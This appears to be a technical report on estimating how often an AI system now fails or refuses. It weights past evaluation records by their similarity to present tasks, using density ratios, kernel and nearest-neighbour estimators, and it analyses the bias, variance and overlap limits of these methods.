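# Weighting past evaluation records by similarity to estimate how an AI system behaves now

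## Past records, changing tasks and the idea of similarity weights

Similarity weighting is a statistical method for estimating how often an AI system does something now, such as failing at a task or refusing a request, from records of its past behaviour. Unlike an ordinary average, which counts every record equally, it gives more weight to records that more closely resemble present conditions. Statisticians have used estimators of this kind since the 1960s to draw smooth curves through scattered data, and weather and economic forecasters apply the same idea when they look for past episodes that resemble the current one. AI developers have reason to try it because they hold large stores of graded behaviour, grading more is slow and expensive, and the tasks that users bring keep changing.

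Similarity weighting has two simpler alternatives. The full-history average is the unweighted mean of all the records, and the recent-window average is the unweighted mean of the latest ones. Both are easy to compute and explain, so a more elaborate method is justified only if it gives better estimates.

### What an evaluation record contains

An evaluation record gives the task, the system version and its settings, the date and a graded outcome for one past case. In most of what follows, the outcome is 1 if the behaviour in question occurred and 0 if it did not. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) proposed a common format for such data and built a public repository that covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). Their format records who produced a result, which model they ran and how they accessed it, the generation settings, the scores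 and, optionally, the individual test cases.

Similarity weighting needs that optional block, which stores the prompt, the output, the score, any error such as a refusal or a timeout, and tags such as subject and difficulty. If a benchmark report gives only a total of 71 per cent, readers cannot work out what the total would have been on a different selection of tasks.

Dates are not always reliable, because the format requires the time a record was created but not the time of the evaluation. A score that a contributor copied last week from an old leaderboard may therefore carry only last week's date. Settings matter just as much. Batzner and colleagues cite the language model LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on the knowledge test MMLU under one evaluation program and 48.8 under another. If an analyst pools those results without their settings, the gap looks like a fifteen-point change in the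 model.

### The task mix and the quantity to estimate

A system's task mix, the distribution of tasks it receives in a given period, changes quickly. Anthropic (2026) compared conversations from November 2025 and February 2026 in the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. On its consumer site, coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent of use and personal use rose from 35 to 42 per cent. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) followed two groups of chatbot users over longer periods. In WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, the share of information gathering fell from 22.7 to 11.3 per cent.

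A shift like that can change how often a system fails even if nothing about the system has changed. Call the kind of task $x$, its share of present use $p(x)$, and the behaviour rate on that kind of task $m(x)$. The behaviour rate across everything the system now receives is then

$$R_{\text{now}} = \sum_x p(x)\, m(x).$$

In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write the expected score of a code-writing model in the same form, but with an integral over prompts instead of a sum. They start from the premise that when the model and scoring rule are fixed, the expected score depends only on the distribution of prompts.

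The discussion from here on uses an invented example. A system receives three types of task. It fails 1 per cent of the time on short questions, 4 per cent on coding help and 10 per cent on agent tasks, which are jobs of many steps in which the system uses tools. The developer has 1,000 old records, mostly of short questions, but users have since moved towards agent tasks. To leave out chance for now, suppose that the old records contain exactly the expected number of failures.

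| Task type | Failure rate | Old records | Failures among them | Old share | Present share | Present ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 1% | 700 | 7 | 70% | 30% | 0.43 |
| Coding help | 4% | 200 | 8 | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Agent tasks | 10% | 100 | 10 | 10% | 40% | 4 |

The full-history average is 25 failures in 1,000 records, or 2.5 per cent. The true failure rate for present use is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 10 = 5.5$ per cent. More records from the old mix would not correct this error, because they would only make the estimate of 2.5 per cent more precise.

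### Two ways for a rate to change

In the example, the tasks changed but the failure rate on each type of task stayed the same. This is a shift in task mix, which statisticians call covariate shift. If the system had instead begun to fail on 3 per cent of short questions, perhaps after an update, that would be a change in behaviour, because the outcome rate would have changed for the same type of task. Statisticians call this concept shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the first as a change in $P(X)$ and the second as a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, where $X$ is the input and $Y$ is the outcome.

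Simple algebra splits any movement in the overall rate into these two parts. Write $q(x)$ for the old shares and $m_{\text{old}}$ and $m_{\text{now}}$ for the old and present rates on each kind of task:

$$R_{\text{now}} - R_{\text{old}} = \sum_x \big(p(x) - q(x)\big)\, m_{\text{old}}(x) \;+\; \sum_x p(x)\,\big(m_{\text{now}}(x) - m_{\text{old}}(x)\big).$$

The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is the effect of behaviour. In the example, the first is 3 percentage points and the second is zero.

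Anthropic found that conversations of people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than those of newer users, with Claude itself judging success. Among conversations with the same narrow task label, the gap was about 3 points, so the tasks that experienced users choose explain only part of it. Anthropic suspects that people learn to use the system better, though early adopters may differ from later ones. Someone weighting records that describe only the task could therefore mistake a change in users for a change in the system's behaviour.

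Old records contain information about $m_{\text{old}}$ but none about $m_{\text{now}}$, so reweighting them can correct for the first sum but not the second. The method therefore assumes that behaviour on a given task has stayed constant.

Leest and colleagues give a small demonstration with a model that predicts which music streaming customers will cancel. They simulated a change in the customer base by drawing more of the less active users, then estimated the model's F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. Their estimates were off by 0.12 on average when they assumed no change, and by 0.01 when they reweighted the old labelled data. The simulated shift satisfied the constancy assumption almost by design, so the result shows that the calculation works when that assumption is true. When they simulated a data fault that broke the link between recorded activity and cancellation,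 reweighting did worse than assuming no change.

### Weights that recover the present rate

The last column of the table divides each type's present share by its old share. This density ratio, $p(x)/q(x)$, measures how much more common a kind of task is now than in the records. Weighting each record by the ratio for its type makes the 7 failures on short questions count as 3, the 8 on coding help as 12, and the 10 on agent tasks as 40, for a total of 55. The weights still add up to 1,000, so the estimated failure rate is 5.5 per cent, which equals the true current rate.

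It works because the old shares cancel:

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, m(x) = \sum_x p(x)\, m(x).$$

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same identity to correct a model of human preferences. It credits the technique to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira and notes that weighted estimates usually have higher variance. One way to reduce this variance is to raise each ratio to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the weights more even. A power of 1 keeps the full correction, and a power of 0 gives the full-history average.

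The cancellation fails where $q(x)$ is zero. If users have started to send voice recordings and the old records contain none, no weight can make up for the gap. Shi and colleagues formally assume that every prompt that can occur in the target set has a nonzero probability of occurring in the source set, a requirement this report calls overlap. Overlap may not be hard to get at a coarse level. Anthropic reports that almost all the work tasks in its February 2026 sample had appeared in an earlier sample, even though their proportions had changed. However, these task categories come from a catalogue of occupations, and one category can include both a ten-line script and a month of engineering.

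### Kernels and nearest neighbours

Density ratios are easy to compute when the tasks are already sorted into three types. But real requests arrive as text, and hardly any two are identical, so the usual approach is to replace "same type" with a distance. A model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets a program compute how far apart two texts are. Records then count for more the closer they are to the current task.

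The standard formula dates from 1964, when two statisticians published it: Nadaraya (1964), in *On Estimating Regression*, a three-page note from Tbilisi, and Watson (1964), in *Smooth Regression Analysis*. Suppose there are $N$ records, with tasks $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and outcomes $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and let $d(x, x_i)$ be the distance from a new task $x$ to the task in record $i$. The Nadaraya-Watson estimate of the behaviour rate at $x$ is

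$$\hat m(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_h\big(d(x, x_i)\big)\, y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_h\big(d(x, x_i)\big)}.$$

The kernel $K_h$ turns distance into weight. The numerator adds up the outcomes, each multiplied by its weight, and the denominator is the total weight, so the result is a weighted average. A common choice is the bell-shaped Gaussian kernel, $K_h(d) = \exp(-d^2/2h^2)$. The bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly the weight fades with distance. A record at distance $h$ gets about 61 per cent of the weight of a record from an identical task, one at $2h$ gets about 14 per cent, and one at $3h$ about 1 per cent.

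The nearest-neighbour method does without the bell curve. It finds the $k$ records closest to $x$, a set written $N_k(x)$, and takes their plain mean:

$$\hat m_k(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in N_k(x)} y_i.$$

The idea behind similarity weights is far older than the formula. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace it in writing to at least the eleventh century. In lecture notes, Meila (2023) describes the kernel method as nearest neighbours with smoothed neighbourhoods, and points out that the nearest-neighbour approach has no training step but requires keeping all the data.

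Textbooks often turn the neighbours' average into a yes-or-no prediction. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, for example, show how to do this by checking whether the average reaches one half. In the running example, this rule would predict that the system never fails, because even agent tasks fail only one time in ten. An estimate of the failure rate should use the average without the threshold.

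Both formulas give a rate for a single task. To get the behaviour rate now, the developer takes $n$ present tasks $x'_1, \dots, x'_n$, computes an estimate for each and averages them. The present tasks need no grades, which is where the saving lies. Rearranged, the kernel version becomes a single weighted sum over the old records:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \hat m(x'_j) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{K_h\big(d(x'_j, x_i)\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} K_h\big(d(x'_j, x_l)\big)}.$$

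Here $w_i$ is the similarity weight of record $i$, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a crude kernel equals 1 when two tasks are of the same type and 0 otherwise. Each $w_i$ is then the density ratio for that type divided by $N$, so the old records each get a weight of 0.43, 1.5 or 4 thousandths, depending on their type. The kernel estimate then equals the density-ratio estimate. A smoother kernel extends the calculation to tasks that nobody has sorted into types.

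### What the bandwidth and k do

As the bandwidth grows, the weights become more equal and the estimate approaches the full-history average. If the bandwidth is very small, the estimate for each task depends on only a handful of similar records, so chance can strongly affect it.

The estimate moves towards the full-history average at a narrower bandwidth than intuition suggests. Suppose the bandwidth in the example is wide enough to give a record of a different type a tenth of the weight of a record of the same type. For an agent task, the 900 records of other types then have a total weight of 90, against 100 for the 100 agent records. The estimated failure rate on agent tasks drops from 10 to about 6 per cent, and the overall estimate drops from 5.5 to 3.8 per cent. The error is worst for the kind of task that has become more common, because that kind is by definition scarcer in the records,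 and it is also where the correction is most needed.

The number of neighbours, $k$, has a similar effect. With $k = 100$, all of an agent task's neighbours can be other agent tasks. With $k = 200$, there are too few agent tasks, and if coding tasks are the next closest, the estimated rate for agent tasks falls to 7 per cent. With $k = 10$, an average over agent-task records is exactly zero about one time in three. In empty regions, a kernel that cuts off at a fixed distance may find no records, which at least reveals the gap, whereas the nearest-neighbour average always uses $k$ records, however remote they are.

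MIT's *Local Methods*, a set of lecture notes, describes the choice as a trade-off between bias, the distance between the estimate's average value and the truth, and variance, the scatter of the estimate from one sample to the next. Raising the tuning parameter typically increases one and reduces the other. People usually choose the setting by cross-validation, in which they hide some of the records, predict them from the rest, and keep the setting with the smallest error. But when the mix of tasks has shifted, the hidden records still come from the old mix. In the example, seven tenths of the score would depend on short questions, so the chosen setting may be a poor one for agent tasks.

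### Similar tasks and similar periods

So far similarity has held between one task and another. It can also hold between whole periods. Describe each past week $t$ by a few features, such as its task mix, the time of year or the product's settings, measure how close each week is to the present one, and average the weekly behaviour rates $\bar y_t$ with weights $v_t$ that add up to 1:

$$\hat R_{\text{period}} = \sum_t v_t\, \bar y_t.$$

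AI usage varies with the calendar. In the June edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) reports that personal use makes up around 35 per cent of chat conversations on weekdays and just under 50 per cent at weekends. Requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the eve of the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on 16 April. A developer who wants to estimate the failure rate for the coming Saturday may therefore learn more from past Saturdays' records than from yesterday's. A regime is a stretch of time like this, or a recurring state, in which conditions are roughly constant.

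With period weights, the estimate cannot be higher than the worst past week's failure rate or lower than the best week's. If every old week in the running example had the same 70/20/10 mix and the expected number of failures, every choice of $v_t$ would give 2.5 per cent. Task weights can give an estimate outside the range of past weeks because they apply to individual records, so they can produce a mix of tasks that no past week had. Period weights, however, can capture conditions that the description of a task leaves out, such as who the users are or which tools were working that week. A developer can also multiply the two weights, so that a record counts heavily only if its task and its period both resemble the present.

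Both baselines are kernel estimates. The full-history average has an infinite bandwidth. In the recent-window average, distance depends only on a record's age, and records get full weight up to a cut-off age and none beyond it. This is close to how such methods began, since Cleveland and Devlin (1988) trace local fitting to work on time series in the early 1930s. They credit Watson, among others, with extending it to general regression.

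### The question of bias and variance

Developers already have to choose between long and short histories. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast the misbehaviour of new OpenAI models by having them answer the openings of past user conversations. They write that conversations from a longer period offer broader coverage and some protection against seasonal swings, while the latest ones may be more like the traffic the model will receive. They chose the longer period but later thought the shorter one might have been better.

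In the running example, the full-history average has a bias of 3 percentage points and very little variance. Suppose the developer also has 50 recent records drawn from the present mix. Their average has no bias, but each failure moves it by 2 points, so variance gives it a typical error of about 3.2 points. The two baselines are therefore about equally inaccurate.

In the example, similarity weights on old records give an estimate with less bias than the full-history average, but only because the example fixes the failure rates and supplies the correct task types. It is less clear than the record counts (1,000 against 50) suggest that the weighted estimate also has less variance than the recent-window average, because 40 of the 55 weighted failures come from just ten failed agent tasks. If chance had produced seven failures on agent tasks instead of ten, the full-history average would have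 fallen from 2.5 to 2.2 per cent, and the weighted estimate from 5.5 to 4.3 per cent.

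## What theory says about the error of a weighted estimate

In the three-type example, the weighted estimate equals the true failure rate of 5.5 per cent only if the old records contain exactly the expected number of failures. Real records vary by chance. To see how much this matters, hold the record counts at 700, 200 and 100 and let only the outcomes vary. If there are $N_x$ old records of type $x$, their observed failure rate has variance $m(x)(1-m(x))/N_x$, and the estimate multiplies that rate by the present share $p(x)$. The variance of the whole estimate is therefore

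$$\sum_x \frac{p(x)^2\, m(x)\,(1-m(x))}{N_x} = (0.013 + 0.173 + 1.440)\times 10^{-4} \approx 1.63\times 10^{-4}.$$

The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is about 1.27 percentage points. A fair comparison with the full-history average must also count bias. The root mean squared error does this, because it is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the variance. The table also includes a recent window of 50 records from the present mix, and a fresh sample of cases drawn from present use and graded now.

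| Estimate | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Root mean squared error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-history average, 1,000 records | −3.00 | 0.49 | 3.04 |
| Recent-window average, 50 records | 0 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Fresh sample, 100 cases | 0 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Weighted estimate, 1,000 records | 0 | 1.27 | 1.27 |

The weighted estimate beats both baselines here, even though it depends heavily on a few failed agent tasks. Those tasks make up a tenth of the records and produce 89 per cent of the variance.

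The calculation treats the present share of each task type as known. If a developer instead estimates these shares from 100 ungraded present tasks, the standard error rises only from 1.27 to 1.34 points. The assumption that behaviour on each type has stayed constant matters much more, and the table provides no test of it.

### How many fresh cases the old records are worth

A single fresh case has variance $0.055 \times 0.945 \approx 0.052$. Dividing that by the variance of the weighted estimate gives 320, so the estimate from the 1,000 old records is about as precise as one from 320 fresh records.

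Analysts usually reach for a shortcut that needs only the weights. Survey statisticians call it Kish's effective sample size:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{700(0.43)^2 + 200(1.5)^2 + 100(4)^2} \approx 459.$$

This is well above 320, and the gap comes from one step in the derivation. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) works through it for importance sampling, the simulation technique that uses the same density-ratio weights. To get a formula free of the outcomes, the derivation treats each outcome's squared distance from the overall mean as unrelated to its weight. In the example the two are closely related. Agent records carry the largest weight, 4, and their average squared distance from the mean is 0.092, against 0.012 for short questions and 0.052 over the whole present mix. The heaviest records are also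 the noisiest, so the shortcut is too optimistic. (It also lets the record counts vary by chance, but that alone would only move 320 to 313.)

The shortcut can also understate how informative the old records are. Suppose short questions failed 10 per cent of the time and agent tasks 1 per cent. The weights would not change, so the shortcut would still give 459, but the old records would estimate the failure rate as precisely as about 980 fresh cases. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, count this among the formula's flaws, because the same weighted sample can estimate one quantity well and another very badly. A developer who estimates refusals and deception from the same records should therefore expect the equivalent number of fresh cases to differ between the two.

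Elvira and colleagues trace the formula's use in simulation to a 1992 technical report by Kong, and they list further defects. The formula ignores bias, and its value can never fall below 1, even when the true variance is infinite. The defect they consider most harmful is that the value cannot exceed the number of records, although a weighted sample can give a more precise estimate than the same number of fresh cases. For example, if the 1,000 old records had been 14 per cent short questions, 28 per cent coding help and 58 per cent agent tasks, with most of the records where outcomes are noisiest, they would have given as precise an estimate as about 1,190 fresh cases. When the outcomes are available, it makes more sense to compute the variance directly, type by type, as above. The formula is still useful as a warning, since a very low value means that a few records dominate the estimate.

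### Bias and variance when tasks have no types

When tasks are not sorted into types, the estimate for each task has to use records from tasks that are only similar to it, which reintroduces bias.

Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon bound the bias in two lines. Suppose that the behaviour rates of two tasks at distance $r$ differ by at most $Lr$, and that the kernel gives no weight to records farther away than the bandwidth $h$. Let $w_i(x)$ be the weight of record $i$ in the estimate at task $x$, with the weights adding up to 1. Then

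$$\big|\mathbb{E}\,\hat m(x) - m(x)\big| = \Big|\sum_i w_i(x)\big(m(x_i)-m(x)\big)\Big| \le \sum_i w_i(x)\, L h = L h.$$

The variance depends on how many records lie within $h$. If tasks vary along $d$ dimensions, that number is roughly proportional to $N h^d$, so the variance of the average is roughly proportional to $1/(N h^d)$. A wider bandwidth therefore lowers the variance but raises the bias.

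The bound $Lh$ is pessimistic if the behaviour rate changes smoothly. Neighbours on one side of the task then have rates that are too low, those on the other side have rates that are too high, and the errors largely cancel. What remains is a bias of order $h^2$, at least away from the edges of the data. With constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, the mean squared error is about

$$c_1 h^4 + \frac{c_2}{N h^d}.$$

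Setting the derivative with respect to $h$ to zero gives the best bandwidth, and putting that back into the expression gives the error:

$$h^* = \left(\frac{d\,c_2}{4\,c_1 N}\right)^{1/(4+d)}, \qquad \text{mean squared error} \propto N^{-4/(4+d)}.$$

Another set of notes from Carnegie Mellon derives the same rate as a special case of a general formula for smooth functions. In one dimension the squared error falls as $N^{-4/5}$, a little slower than the $N^{-1}$ of an ordinary average. The best bandwidth also shrinks slowly, by only 13 per cent when the number of records doubles. A developer cannot calculate the best bandwidth from the formula for $h^*$, because $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the unknown behaviour rates, but the formula does show what the developer can expect to gain from more data.

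The gain falls off quickly as $d$ grows. With 1,000 records in one dimension, the squared error is proportional to $1{,}000^{-4/5} = 10^{-2.4}$. Matching that in ten dimensions takes about $2.5 \times 10^8$ records, because $N^{-4/14} = 10^{-2.4}$ gives $N = 10^{8.4}$. The table shows the same calculation for other dimensions, without the constants.

| Dimensions | Records that give the precision of 1,000 in one dimension |
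|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 16,000 |
| 5 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 250,000,000 |

Carnegie Mellon's notes on density estimation, where the same rate appears, call the effect of dimension "brutal". The cause is geometric. If records fill a cube evenly, a smaller cube that holds 1 per cent of them spans 1 per cent of the range in one dimension, but 63 per cent of the range along every axis in ten dimensions, so its "neighbours" have little in common with the task at the centre.

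Embeddings typically have hundreds of coordinates or more, but the coordinates need not vary independently. Viel (2026), in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, proves that the error of a nearest-neighbour average shrinks at a rate that depends on the intrinsic dimension rather than on the number of coordinates. The intrinsic dimension describes how fast the number of records grows as a ball around a task expands. If the tasks lie close to a three-dimensional surface inside a thousand-dimensional space, the rate is the one for three dimensions, and the analyst can compute the estimate without knowing the surface or its dimension. Only experiments can show whether an embedding keeps tasks with similar failure rates close together.

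The same arithmetic is an argument against adding features to the distance freely. Each independent one, such as the length of the conversation or the age of the record, can add a dimension. (How far back in time to look has a theory of its own.)

### Why an average is easier than a single task

A developer who wants the overall behaviour rate does not need an accurate estimate for each task. Suppose the developer in the running example estimates the failure rate for each present task by copying the outcome of one randomly chosen old record of the same type. Each agent task then gets an estimate of either 0 or 1, which is useless when the true rate is 10 per cent. But the 400 agent tasks among the 1,000 present ones will use nearly all of the 100 old agent records, and the random errors mostly average out. The standard error of the overall rate is 1.46 points, not much worse than the 1.27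 points from using every record of the right type.

Portier, Truquet and Yamane (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Sampling for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, turn this into a method for tasks without types:

1. For each ungraded present task, find the $k$ closest graded records.
2. Pick one of them at random and copy its outcome.
3. Average the copied outcomes.

With $N$ old records and $n$ present tasks (they write $n$ and $m$ for these numbers), they prove that the error is of order

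$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{1/d} + \frac{1}{\sqrt N} + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

The first term is bias. A ball of radius $r$ holds about $N r^d$ records, so the $k$-th neighbour lies at a distance of about $(k/N)^{1/d}$, and the behaviour rate can change in proportion to that distance. The $1/\sqrt N$ term comes from randomness in the old outcomes, and the $1/\sqrt n$ term comes from randomness in which present tasks the developer drew.

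The second term does not depend on $k$. For a single task, averaging over $k$ neighbours gives an error of order $1/\sqrt k$, which is why textbooks recommend letting $k$ grow with the amount of data. When many such estimates are averaged, the noise falls as $1/\sqrt N$ whatever $k$ is, because the average already pools records from all over the task space. A larger $k$ then only raises the bound on the bias, so the error bound is lowest at $k=1$. Viel makes the same point more generally: the average of local estimates can become accurate as data accumulate even if the individual estimates do not.

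Bias does not average out in this way. If the nearest old agent tasks are mostly easier than the present ones, every copy errs in the same direction. Averaging therefore helps a lot in low dimensions but little in high ones. When behaviour rates change at most in proportion to distance, the best possible error at a single task is of order $N^{-1/(2+d)}$. In one dimension, Portier and colleagues improve this from $N^{-1/3}$ to $N^{-1/2}$, the rate of an ordinary average. In ten dimensions, they improve it only from $N^{-1/12}$ to $N^{-1/10}$. Halving the error would then take about 4,100 times as many records for a single task and about 1,000 times as many for the average, and few developers could collect that many in either case.

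Their simulations follow this pattern. In one, the old data fill a cube evenly and the present data fill only half of it, so the true mean is 0 in the old data and 0.5 in the present data. The uncorrected average stayed wrong as they added records, up to 10,000. In five and ten dimensions, the two best methods they tried were copying from a single neighbour and kernel mean matching, which chooses weights that make the old inputs resemble the new ones. Kernel mean matching did better than copying in five dimensions with 100 to 1,000 records. Increasing $k$ to the logarithm of $N$ did not improve accuracy.

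When Portier and colleagues used the corrected data to train prediction models on four standard datasets, no method was best on all four. On Californian house prices, copying had a mean squared error of 0.146, while every density-ratio method had an error of at least 2.9. But two density-ratio methods did better than copying on a diabetes dataset. The team created the shifts by biased resampling, which guarantees that the assumption of constant behaviour holds in these tests.

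Smoothness also reduces the bias here. Viel, Truquet and Yamane (2025) show in *Convergence rate for Nearest Neighbour matching* that the bias falls to order $(k/N)^{2/d}$ in two or more dimensions if the behaviour rate and the density of the old tasks both vary smoothly and the region of tasks has a reasonably regular boundary. With a single neighbour, the error then shrinks as fast as that of an ordinary average in up to four dimensions, instead of two. In ten dimensions, halving the bias would take 32 times as many records instead of 1,000 times.

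Fitting a polynomial to each neighbourhood, instead of taking a plain mean, in theory removes the bias problem in any dimension if the behaviour rate is smooth enough. But Viel notes that each neighbourhood must contain at least as many records as the polynomial has coefficients. Viel suggests a default degree of half the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, a polynomial of that degree has 3,003 coefficients, three times the number of records in the example.

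### Counting matches to estimate the density ratio

Copying outcomes from neighbours looks unlike density-ratio weighting, but the two turn out to be closely related. Let $K_k(i)$ be the number of present tasks that have record $i$ among their $k$ nearest records. Lin, Ding and Han (2021), in *Estimation based on nearest neighbor matching*, study the quantity

$$\hat r_k(x_i) = \frac{N}{n}\cdot\frac{K_k(i)}{k}$$

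and prove that it converges to the density ratio at $x_i$ if $k$ grows with the data, but more slowly than $N$.

In the running example, with $N = n = 1{,}000$ and $k = 100$, each of the 400 present agent tasks has all 100 old agent records as its neighbours. For each of those records, $K_k(i) = 400$ and the estimated ratio is $400/100 = 4$, the correct value. Each of the 300 present short questions picks 100 of the 700 old ones, so an old short question gets about 43 matches, for a ratio of 0.43. The method finds these ratios without estimating the old and present densities separately or labelling the task types.

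The nearest-neighbour average over present tasks equals $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \hat r_k(x_i)\,y_i$, so computing it already uses these ratios as weights. The counts are also quick to compute, because a search tree finds the neighbours in time that grows only slightly faster than the number of records. Methods that obtain the ratio by optimisation commonly take time proportional to the square of that number.

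Loog had already used the counts with $k=1$ to train classifiers in *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (2021), first presented in 2012. Many old records get no match when $k=1$, so Loog also tried adding one to every count. With one of two kinds of classifier, the add-one version was the best of five weighting methods in 16 of 28 comparisons.

When there are as many present tasks as old records, however, adding one puts the estimated rate exactly halfway between the weighted estimate and the full-history average. In the example, the estimate would fall from 5.5 per cent to 4.0. This caution may help a classifier, but it would bring back half of the bias for a developer who wants to know the present failure rate.

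### One neighbour or many

Portier and colleagues recommend $k=1$, while Lin and colleagues insist that $k$ must grow. Both are right, because they ask for different things.

With $k=1$, the count for a single record is a poor estimate of its density ratio. In the example an old agent record gets four matches on average, but chance alone could easily make it two or seven, and about two thirds of the old short questions get none. Lin and colleagues want each ratio to be accurate. They show that its mean squared error is at most of order

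$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{2/d} + \frac1k + \frac{N}{kn}.$$

Here a larger $k$ does reduce the variance. If $N$ and $n$ are similar, the best $k$ is proportional to $N^{2/(2+d)}$. With 1,000 records, and ignoring constants, that is about 100 neighbours in one dimension and about 3 in ten dimensions. Errors in individual weights matter less for the overall behaviour rate, because the extra matches a record gets by chance would usually have gone to a neighbour with a similar failure rate.

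But uneven weights do increase the estimate's variance, and an analysis of convergence rates doesn't show this. Each record has a catchment area, the set of possible tasks for which it is among the $k$ nearest records. When $k=1$, the sizes of these areas stay uneven however dense the records become, so some outcomes always count for more than they should. The increase is easy to calculate in one dimension, when the old and present mixes are the same and present tasks are unlimited. Chance in the old outcomes then contributes $1 + 1/(2k)$ times the variance that equal weights would give, which is 50 per cent more with one neighbour and 5 per cent more with ten. The bound of Portier and colleagues treats a variance of $1.5/N$ and a variance of $1/N$ as the same rate. The difference matters to Lin and colleagues because they want the estimate to reach the lowest variance that any well-behaved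 method can achieve in large samples.

Viel and colleagues work out when both aims are compatible. They study the average treatment effect, the mean difference a treatment makes. To estimate it, the analyst fills in each patient's missing outcome from the $k$ most similar patients in the other group. Under their smoothness conditions, the estimate reaches the lowest possible variance without further correction in up to three dimensions if $k$ grows slowly. In two dimensions $k^2$ must stay small compared with the number of records, and in three $k^4$ must. With 10,000 records, $k$ must therefore be well below 100 in two dimensions and well below 10 in three.

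The choice of $k$ also affects the error bars. A common way to compute them is the bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the data. Abadie and Imbens showed in 2008 that the simple bootstrap fails when the number of matches stays fixed. *Gaussian and Bootstrap Approximation for Matching-based Average Treatment Effect Estimators* (2024) recounts this result and proves that a modified bootstrap works if that number grows at a suitable rate. A developer who uses a single neighbour therefore needs another way to measure uncertainty.

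Using a few neighbours is sensible when the tasks vary in one or two ways and records are plentiful. In higher dimensions, bias is the larger problem, and fixing it requires something other than tuning $k$.

### Correcting the bias with a regression

Abadie and Imbens proposed such a remedy in 2011, and Lin and colleagues analyse it. The idea is to fit a model $\hat\mu(x)$ that predicts the outcome from the task, and to use it to adjust for the remaining difference between a task and its matches. They work with treatment effects. For a behaviour rate, the same construction is

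$$\hat R_{\text{bc}} = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat\mu(x'_j) + \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat r_k(x_i)\,\big(y_i-\hat\mu(x_i)\big).$$

The first sum is the model's average prediction for the present tasks. The second adds up the model's errors on the old records, with more weight on records that resemble the present tasks.

Suppose present agent tasks take 16 steps on average, their nearest old records average 12, and in the model the failure rate rises by half a percentage point per step. Matching alone would give the failure rate of 12-step tasks. The correction adds 2 points to the estimate for agent tasks and, because they make up 40 per cent of present use, 0.8 points to the overall estimate.

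This estimator is doubly robust, which means it needs either good weights or a good model, but not both. If the weights converge to the true density ratio, the second sum cancels the errors of a bad model. If the model is right, its errors on old records average zero, so bad weights add little error. Lin and colleagues also show that a version that fits the model on one part of the data and computes its errors on another reaches the lowest possible variance, provided that $k$ grows at a suitable rate and both the densities and the model are good enough.

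Double robustness does not protect an estimate when the weights and the outcome model are both wrong. This is most likely where old records are scarce, because the weights there depend on a few distant matches and the outcome model has to extrapolate.

### Missing and thin overlap

Every result so far requires old records near the present tasks. Portier and colleagues, for instance, assume that the density of old tasks never drops below some positive level wherever present tasks occur. Overlap in this sense either holds or fails, but real records often thin out gradually.

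Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure how badly they thin out. Take a ball of radius $r$ around a present task. Let $Q$ be the share of present tasks that fall in it and $P$ the share of old ones. The transfer exponent $\gamma$ is the smallest number for which, with some constant $C$ and with $r$ measured relative to the diameter of the whole space,

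$$P(\text{ball}) \ge C\, r^{\gamma}\, Q(\text{ball})$$

holds for balls of every size around essentially every present task. It describes how fast old records become scarce relative to present tasks as the ball shrinks. Their examples cover the range:

- If the density ratio has an upper limit, then $\gamma = 0$. The running example belongs here, because no type is more than four times as common now as it was.
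- If present tasks spread evenly between −1 and 1 while the density of old ones is proportional to $|x|^{\gamma}$, the old records thin out towards the centre and the exponent is $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 2$, a tenth of present tasks lie within 0.1 of the centre, but only a thousandth of old ones do. A thousand records would provide about one for that whole region.
- If present tasks vary in fewer ways than old ones, $\gamma$ is the difference in dimension. This could happen if old requests varied along five dimensions and a new template fixed two of them, which gives $\gamma = 2$. In the opposite direction, from templated records to free-form requests, $\gamma$ is infinite.
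- If some present tasks have no old records around them at all, like the voice recordings mentioned earlier, $\gamma$ is also infinite.

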